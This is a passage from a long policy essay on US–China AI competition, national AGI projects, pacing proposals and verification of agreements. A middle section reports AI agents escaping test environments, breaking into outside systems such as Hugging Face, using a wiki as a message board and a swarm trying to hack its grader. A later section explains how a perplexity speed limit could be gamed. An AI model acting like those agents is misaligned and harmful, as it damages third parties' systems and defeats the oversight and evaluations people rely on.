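A national project would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands because it could free rulers from their need for human cooperation, which has always restrained them. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs help from soldiers, police and officials, and some will refuse. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to reject. AI could also search everyone's data for potential opponents, which once took thousands of informers. Private labs could misuse the same abilities, but several labs with different owners can expose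 or resist one another. If one project held all the best models, neither Congress nor a court would have a comparable model to investigate it with.

Conner wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. These safeguards would suit a regulator, which makes separate decisions that a judge can review. They would do less to restrain a national project, where a few insiders could secretly change a model's instructions. Such a project would need inspectors who had technical access and answered to Congress, and no official should be able to change the instructions its models follow without someone else's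 approval.

### Too urgent to wait, too soon to be ready

Short timelines make government action more urgent but leave less time to do it well. The Manhattan Project took about three years from the army's takeover in 1942 to the first test. A project that started in January 2027 and moved as fast would finish around the end of 2029, too late if AGI arrives in 2028. The government could save time by seizing the existing labs, but researchers might resign, and reorganisation would take months when delay mattered most. If AGI is 15 years away, the government has time to build a competent institution but much less reason to accept the risks of a monopoly.

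Testing is quicker to set up, although it also takes expertise. Federal inspectors had been certifying aircraft since the 1920s when Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. AI regulators have few accidents to learn from, and the models change every few months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order provided no new money and left unclear who would do much of the technical work. If the government collects sensitive details about every frontier model before it can protect them, it also gives foreign spies a new target.

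This favours building on the testing that CAISI already does with the labs' cooperation. Congress could give CAISI more staff and make testing compulsory for the four dangers on Amodei's list. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) similarly calls for Congress to make the order's voluntary framework compulsory. The law could set a deadline for each decision and expire after a few years, which would limit the damage if Congress had misjudged the technology. It could also specify what evidence would justify an emergency takeover of a lab, who could authorise one and when it would have to end. Otherwise a president may have to write those rules within days of a lab reporting a serious danger.

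## Does treating AI as a race create the danger it warns of?

Chip bans, secret licensing rules and emergency takeovers are easier to justify once a government believes a rival is racing it to superintelligence. Some critics think this belief is a large part of the danger because it leads both countries to build faster and trust each other less. The evidence partly supports them. American chip controls sped up China's effort to make its own chips, but there is little sign that talk of a race has pushed Beijing to race for superintelligence, and the rivalry predates talk of AGI.

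### Securing a nation or securing humanity

Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify extraordinary measures. In the theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, somebody with authority has to persuade an audience that a danger threatens the survival of something, usually the state. The number of deaths doesn't determine whether people see an issue this way. Nobody expects a country to bomb a neighbour's power station because its smoke drifts over the border and kills ten people a year, but many people would expect it to respond with bombs if a missile from the same place killed five.

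Nathan Sears asked in a 2023 doctoral thesis why great powers so often fail to deal with threats to everyone. He studied ten cases, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and AI. When they failed, governments put protecting their own nation from its rivals above protecting humanity. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not give up its work on a bomb while the Americans had one.

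Ten cases can't show that thinking about national security caused the failures. Governments are most likely to think that way when a technology offers military power, which would make cooperation difficult anyway. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer weren't useful as weapons, and industry found substitutes for them. Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI. Sears counts efforts to control them as a partial success, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them.

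### Can a forecast bring about a race?

In 2024 a critic of Aschenbrenner applied Sears's distinction to *Situational Awareness*. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. He uses the word "existential" seven times, but only one use clearly refers to a danger from AI to everyone. Word counts are crude evidence. Two of the three principles he calls "AGI realism" are about national security and American leadership, which is more telling.

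The critic argues that Aschenbrenner is promoting the future he claims to predict. A trillion-dollar build-out and a government project would be unlikely unless somebody persuaded Washington that the nation's survival depended on them. Without that persuasion, AGI might take much longer to arrive, and governments would give up less by pausing. The critic also finds a contradiction in Aschenbrenner's argument, which holds that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence and that China will come to understand this. If China does understand it, China has a reason to attack before the American project is finished, and if it doesn't, the United States has less need to hurry.

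For race talk to create the danger, four things would have to be true:

1. Officials believe it.
2. They do something they would not otherwise have done.
3. China responds by racing, or by becoming more hostile.
4. Both countries end up in more danger than if the United States had held back.

Some officials believed Aschenbrenner's essay. Five months after it appeared, the commission that advises Congress on China called for the kind of Manhattan-style programme the essay described. But no national project had taken shape two years after the essay, and the main American chip controls date from October 2022, long before he wrote it.

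The critic's argument is stronger when applied to a decade of race talk than to one essay. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

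The best evidence of a Chinese response concerns chips. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that China had been building a chip industry for decades, but that American controls under Trump and Biden made self-sufficiency a much higher priority. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had supplied at least 90 percent before 2023. Some of that change happened because Nvidia could no longer sell its best products there. Fear of Chinese AI therefore helped provoke a national effort in China, but it was an effort to make chips. The same controls also slowed Chinese labs, so they may have made the contest both more hostile and less close.

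Describing AI as a race may also have weakened the position of people in China who want safety rules. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan that began by describing a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made it very hard to argue for guardrails. This is one person's remark, and the two governments still agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in 2026.

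In mid-November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the article does not call for slowing down and may express only the journal's view. Still, the warning is an example of what Sears means by securing humanity, and it appeared after almost ten years of race talk.

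### Is racing in anyone's interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They use "racing" to mean letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive a country's AI decisions. They identify four assumptions behind racing and dispute two of them.

| Assumption | Their view |
|---|---|
| AGI is feasible soon. | They accept this for the sake of argument. |
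| Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage. | Doubtful. The leader may need to be many generations ahead, and rivals can steal its models or sabotage its work. |
| A country's security depends on who gains that advantage. | They accept this. |
| Rivals are racing or will race. | No race to AGI had begun when they wrote, and a country that races makes it more likely that others will. |

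Much of their case is about the harms of racing. They list five kinds of catastrophe: AI escaping human control, its owners using it to dominate the world, preventive war, a series of shocks that breaks down society, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Making AI obey its designers would directly solve only the first. The others also require laws, treaties and institutions, which can't keep up with a race.

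Racing also harms AI safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that better models can do some of this research. That could make up for the lost time, but only if labs use the models for safety work when they could use them to get further ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument with invented payoffs for one of two countries, and stress that the ranking of the payoffs matters more than their size.

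| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a race included | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With a decisive advantage less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation included | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. By the third stage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, racing is no longer the dominant choice, because racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. But a country that has any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race, because it loses nothing if the rival holds back and gains if the rival races.

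Only the benefits of cooperation change the answer. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. With the final payoffs, a country should hold back if:

5*p* > 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

So *p* must be above one-third. If cooperation made mutual restraint worth only 3.5, *p* would have to be above two-thirds. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely and how valuable cooperation is, and they say judging its likelihood is outside their paper's scope.

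The paper also mentions the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, but sets it aside. If a race were likely enough to end in extinction, "both race" would be worth less than 0, and a country should hold back whatever its rival did. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be almost as bad as extinction could accept everything else in the paper and still want to race.

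Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose cooperation through enforceable agreements on safety testing, joint safety research and, if the risks are too high, a shared decision not to build AGI. They cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate. They are undecided about deterrence by sabotage. It might provide more time, but better chips and algorithms would eventually let projects run without the large data centres that rivals can attack. Countries might also train AI to defeat each other, which could make the AI more likely to seek power.

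### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's government and China's AI companies seem to want different things. Transformer reports that the "AI Plus" initiative, the country's main AI strategy, is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI.

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* sets out both sides of the debate as it stood in early 2025. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for the development of general AI in 2023, but the Party's newspaper then explained the term as AI that can do many kinds of tasks. A ministry that funded work on general AI wanted data centres with 1,024 processors, half the number DeepSeek said it used to train V3.

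China's new five-year plan gives Beijing more control over where data centres go. DigiChina's *Forum* explains this as an attempt to stop local officials from wasting money on sites without enough electricity or demand, but this policy, too, could be mistaken for the start of a national AGI project.

Other Chinese statements make AI sound more like a race. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. In 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who has briefed Xi, called AI the "strategic commanding height" of competition between great powers. Several Chinese labs openly want AGI. DeepSeek's founder says, "Our destination is AGI," and Moonshot's founder has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Baidu's chief executive, by contrast, said that the best AI at the time was far from AGI.

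By November 2026, Z.ai (Zhipu) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* judges that China is not close to self-improving AI.

Spending also suggests that China is not trying to outbuild the United States. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. China's low spending could reflect a shortage of chips and capital as much as a lack of ambition. Its use of the chips it had is better evidence, because it spread the estimated one million AI chips it added in 2024 over many small sites. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would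 probably have brought more of them together.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes China as competing to make AI cheaper to run, get more people using it and build it into machines. Unitree, a Chinese company, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and AI for robots is a key target of a new $138 billion state investment fund. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, adds that Beijing wants cheap, open-weight models to spread abroad. However, *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that surveys contradict each other about whether China is ahead in using AI.

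The American government isn't clearly racing to AGI either. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and that David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The two governments may therefore be competing for customers and factories while American labs race each other to AGI.

The Chinese government probably isn't racing to superintelligence, although some Chinese labs would like to get there. Public denials are weak evidence, because a government that was secretly racing could publish them too. For example, in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in a Chinese state magazine, Liang (2026) hopes that technological rivalry won't turn into domination or permanent confrontation. A race for cheap models and robots can also threaten the United States, since they are useful to an army.

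### Who benefits from race talk?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". American companies have used this argument for years. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was to how it chose which models to cover. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also invoked China, but Congress did not enact the ban.

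Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. But China kept security assessments and strict content controls, and Baidu waited months for permission to release its chatbot to the public.

His best argument is that a country gives up protection for an advantage that rivals can erase within months. His claim that good rules often help innovation is less certain for AI, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. Fear of China can also lead to more regulation. It helped produce the chip controls, and Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter ones.

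Some people who warn about China also profit from the alarm. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essay appeared, and by 2026 it reportedly managed over $1.5 billion.

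A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Wang later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for dominance. Transformer discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI attract investment partly because they are nearly impossible to check now. That criticism is fair for predictions of a transformed civilisation, but less fair for Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing power and benchmarks, most of which have held up.

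### An AI that may not obey its owner

A country can use superintelligence to dominate others only if it controls the superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very rapid self-improvement, which supporters of racing expect to produce a decisive lead, also makes losing control more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a race the United States has a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence before China, and whoever builds it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. Suppose also that racing raises the US chance of being first to 80 percent but lowers the builder's chance of control to 60 percent.

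| Outcome | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is first and keeps control | 45% | 48% |
| China is first and keeps control | 45% | 12% |
| Nobody has control | 10% | 40% |

Racing barely improves the American chance of success and mostly replaces Chinese victories with disasters, so it makes sense only to someone who considers the two almost equally bad. If racing lowered the chance of control only to 85 percent, the American chance of success would rise to 68 percent and the risk of disaster only to 15 percent. Both supporters and critics of racing therefore need to know how much haste reduces control, which nobody has measured.

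### The case for staying ahead

Someone can accept much of this evidence and still want the United States to stay ahead. China began its large state chip funds in 2014 and published its AI plan in 2017, years before most American officials thought about AGI. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for attack and defence. They would still want it if American executives stopped talking about a race. A private Chinese lab could also reach AGI without a government plan, and the state could then take control of it. If the American government waited for proof of a national project, it might find out about this too late.

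A comfortable lead should also leave more room for caution. Aschenbrenner argues this, and the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests it for a leader that knows it is far ahead. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values.

The weak point in the case for racing is its assumption that the leader would use its lead to be careful. In the late 1950s, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, note that the leading Democrat in the Senate described DeepSeek's 2025 model as AI's "Sputnik moment". A government that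 had spent years treating AI as a matter of national survival might find it hard to slow down, even with a large lead.

An American lab's closest rivals are also American. A year's lead over China gives Anthropic little room for caution if OpenAI is a month behind. To turn a national lead into safer AI, the United States would need some way to restrain competition between its own labs.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

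If talk of a race creates the danger, major Chinese decisions should follow American ones, and American restraint should make Chinese restraint more likely. If the rivalry would exist anyway, China's programmes should continue whatever Washington says. The history of chips partly supports both views, since China's effort to make its own began before the American export controls but sped up after them. Easing the controls did not easily reverse that effort, as Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 even after Washington allowed them again. This is evidence against expecting quick results from concessions, but it is also a reason to avoid provoking such a programme in the first place.

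ChinaTalk suggests watching for a large concentration of resources in China and a change of tone in its public statements. China might also stop its labs from publishing model weights or prevent leading researchers from travelling. These changes would support the critics' view if they came soon after the United States announced a national AGI project, but would support the view of those who want to stay ahead if they came during a period of American restraint.

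The claim that a lead makes labs more careful is easier to test. Researchers could record how long American labs test each model and how often they delay a release, then compare periods when Chinese models were close with periods when they were far behind. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when no Chinese lab had released anything similar, which fits the claim but is only one case. A larger lead would probably make labs more careful if they cut their testing whenever a Chinese model catches up, but staying ahead of China won't prevent those cuts if labs make them mainly when another American lab is about to release a model.

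## Could the United States slow down, alone or together with China?

The United States could probably slow its frontier labs by a few months without falling behind China, because it has far more computing power. A slowdown of a year or more would be much riskier unless China slowed down too. In autumn 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not published any limits on AI development or any way to check that such limits are being followed.

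### What changed in 2026

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for "pacing", or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible. According to a summary of their letter by IFP, an American think tank, they wrote that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should develop the ability to slow it through international coordination.

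That summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked, unprompted, computers unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its performance. Parrack lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into a parks app in New South Wales and a German software wiki, which they used as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

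The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm behaving the same way could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That timing is his own estimate, and he runs a competitor of OpenAI, although he says Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. His other reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, a claim METR's study of Anthropic later supported.

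Amodei saw little point in a pause when campaigners called for one in 2023. Models couldn't yet act coherently on their own, so studying them for longer would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat, deceive and attack computers, and researchers with more time could learn how to prevent this.

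### Amodei's three steps and their limit

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier lab gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the lab trains its models. Banks already have government supervisors who work alongside their staff.
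2. Coordination among democracies: labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. It also calls for a law that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and for the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

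Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that every lab joined could help it stay in front. This is a good objection to voluntary promises but a much weaker one to a law that also bound Anthropic.

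On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its commitments are voluntary for now. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

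Amodei argues that without China's cooperation, democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. He fears that Chinese labs would then take the risks American labs were avoiding, or that China would control its AI and use it to dominate democracies militarily.

To see how tight this limit is, suppose American labs are seven months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese labs continue at the old American pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. In that time the American labs make the progress they would otherwise have made in seven months, so they gain seven months for safety work. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 28 months, but the gain is still seven months.

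Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The current American lead would provide little more than half a year, so the rest would have to come from a bigger lead or an agreement with China. Half a year may be an underestimate, because Chinese labs advance partly by copying American models and would have less to copy if American labs slowed down.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack from which the victim can't recover. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI might escape American control but would obey Beijing. That is partly unfair, since Amodei also mentions that AI could escape Chinese control. But Bauschard's first point suggests a more selective slowdown, in which American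 labs slow the automation of AI research but keep up in cyber defence.

### Can the lead in computing power pay for a slowdown?

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without unacceptable consequences. In Parrack's version, labs would limit the computing power they use for research but continue to use finished models.

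The argument rests on chips because China could steal a model overnight but would need years to overcome its chip shortage. According to Epoch AI, better algorithms would get around the shortage only if they helped labs with few chips much more than labs with many. Algorithms that helped both equally would leave a tenfold gap unchanged. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or in Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model, that Chinese labs are more efficient than American ones.

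Extra chips don't speed up research in proportion, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast fits a square-root relation, provided both labs' models are equally good:

relative research speed = √(relative computing power)

The table applies this relation to an American lab that uses only some of its chips for research, while its Chinese counterpart uses all of its own.

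| Share of the American lab's chips used for research | Its computing power for research, relative to the Chinese lab's | Its research speed, relative to the Chinese lab's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 29% | 1 | 1 |
| 14% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the American lab still extends its lead and has 43 percent of its chips left for safety, security and customers. Parrack suggests something similar, with research spending at perhaps twice China's.

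If American labs can do research almost twice as fast, their lead should have been growing, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of about seven months since 2023. American labs may be using many of their chips to serve customers, or Chinese labs may be making up the difference by copying. If copying is the main reason, then until American labs are more secure, the table overstates how much the United States can slow down. Parrack counts the time to improve that security as a benefit of pacing.

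Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow a lab down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lab that works at 80 percent speed for a year loses 2.4 months, so it loses no time overall if caution prevents 2.4 months of stoppages. OpenAI's experience in 2026 makes this believable, but one lab's bad year doesn't show that slower labs have fewer accidents.

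Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its chips while American companies go on competing. If four American labs equally shared nine times China's computing power, each would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project and could do research 1.5 times as fast. A lab with a ninth of the American total would have no advantage. Pooling would leave the United States less room to slow down. But China has spread its chips over many small sites, so pooling them would take time, and American intelligence might notice.

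The second danger is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If the American lab's advantage in computing power fell from 3.5 times to 1.5 times, it would need two-thirds of its chips to match the Chinese lab's research speed. Chips are therefore a poor thing to trade for Chinese restraint, since selling them would reduce the advantage that makes American restraint safe. China may not want the chips on offer, either. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, according to AsiaOne.

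American labs could also slow down too much and fall behind by accident. At 1.9 times the Chinese speed, a lab three months behind would catch up in a little over three months. But the square-root relation assumes that both countries have equally good models. If China's better models were already speeding up its research, catching up would take longer and might become impossible. The United States would also have to notice that it was behind, which could be hard if China kept its best models secret. A cautious version of pacing would therefore keep chips in reserve and return to full speed well before the lead was gone.

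### Would a slowdown be a gift to China?

Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by making the open-weight model on which everyone else builds or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's slowdown plan threatens both.

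Leavy is right that some safety rules don't suit open-weight models. For example, requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would amount to a ban on open-weight models. Congress could exempt those that are well behind the frontier. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. But China gained this lead while American labs were working at full speed, so more speed at the frontier is unlikely to win it back.

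The charge about superintelligence depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If it stays within Amodei's limit, China at worst catches up, and if Parrack is right about chips, the United States could stay ahead. A two-year slowdown without Chinese restraint could well be the gift Leavy describes. Altman accepted that there was pressure from China but drew a different conclusion from Trump's. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote when OpenAI cut back its own development in September.

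### A speed limit based on perplexity

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

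They suggest using perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicised a week earlier. Perplexity falls when a lab trains with more chips or finds better algorithms, so a limit on perplexity would cover some of the progress that a limit on chips misses.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

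An invented example shows how a lab could cheat. Before an official test, it mixes its model's predictions with blind guesses over a large vocabulary, giving the guesses 10 percent of the weight. The model now assigns about a tenth less probability to the correct next word, so its loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rises by about:

−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105

The trick keeps the words in the same order of likelihood, and the lab can remove the guesses after the test. OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.156 a year in 2026, so the trick would hide about eight months of progress. Evaluators inside the lab could catch it by examining the code, but outsiders who saw only the test result could not.

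A lab could also obey the limit honestly and still build a much stronger model through reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o. More reinforcement learning may teach models to fool their graders, which is close to what the swarm of agents tried to do. A limit that combined perplexity with private tests of hacking and research skill would be harder to game, but labs would probably take longer to agree on it.

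### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials held further talks on AI just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls these the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI.

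At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The next day's White House fact sheet nevertheless announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November, and the channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz notes that the fact sheet left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

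The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still due, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no clear public record shows that the separate dialogue met that month.

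BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase with no clear public definition so far. The promise about military AI comes from Bessent's account on American television. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the promise would work.

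Other countries have tried to go further. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

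| Date in 2026 | Commitment or appeal | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | A White House fact sheet | Which incidents count, and who answers |
| 29 September | White House accord with six AI companies | A signed, voluntary text | Who would enforce it |
| 9 November | Paris Call | A text signed by six countries and ten companies | Deadlines and common risk limits |
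| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" | A press report | What the guardrails are |
| 19 November | Humans in military decisions | Bessent's account | Which decisions, and how to check |
| 23 November | UN appeal for a global framework | A call by Guterres | Whether governments will respond |

Neither signed text commits China to anything. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

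Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but consider AI so important to their competition that strong joint action is very difficult. Anthropic thinks the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it first defends its lead in computing power. China would then have less hope of winning a race, but also less reason to accept a deal that kept it in second place. The Soviet Union signed the first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, after it had caught up with the United States in missile numbers. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that a large lead makes a rival more willing to sign.

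### What could each side check?

IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Physical things are the easiest to verify. Satellites can find large data centres, and inspectors can count chips and measure a site's electricity use. These checks show how much computing power a country has, but not how it uses that power. A limit on total chips would therefore be easier to verify than Parrack's version of pacing, which restricts research but not other uses of computing power.

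Evaluators embedded in a lab could tell how it uses its chips, because they would see its records and could ask its staff about new methods. But an American evaluator inside DeepSeek, or a Chinese one inside Anthropic, could also take the lab's best ideas home. A Cold War arrangement offers a partial solution. From 1988, American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both checked what left the plant without touring the production lines. This worked because missiles are too big to smuggle out, but an algorithm would be much easier to hide.

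Each country could instead place its own evaluators in its own labs and exchange a few agreed figures, such as the size of the largest training run. IFP wants national AI institutes to jointly develop the technical means for verification. Until they do, each government would have to trust evaluators who answer to its rival.

Algorithmic progress and hidden sites would be the hardest to detect, and each makes the other harder to detect. If both countries agreed not to train models above a capability level that takes 100,000 chips to reach on the day they sign, a secret site of that size would use 200 megawatts, at about two kilowatts a chip, which is hard to conceal. As algorithms improve, a cheater needs fewer chips to reach the same level. The table compares the rate of improvement that Aschenbrenner assumed with one three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, which is the top of Cotra's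 range for what METR's findings about Anthropic imply.

| Time since signing | Chips needed at Aschenbrenner's rate | Chips needed at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
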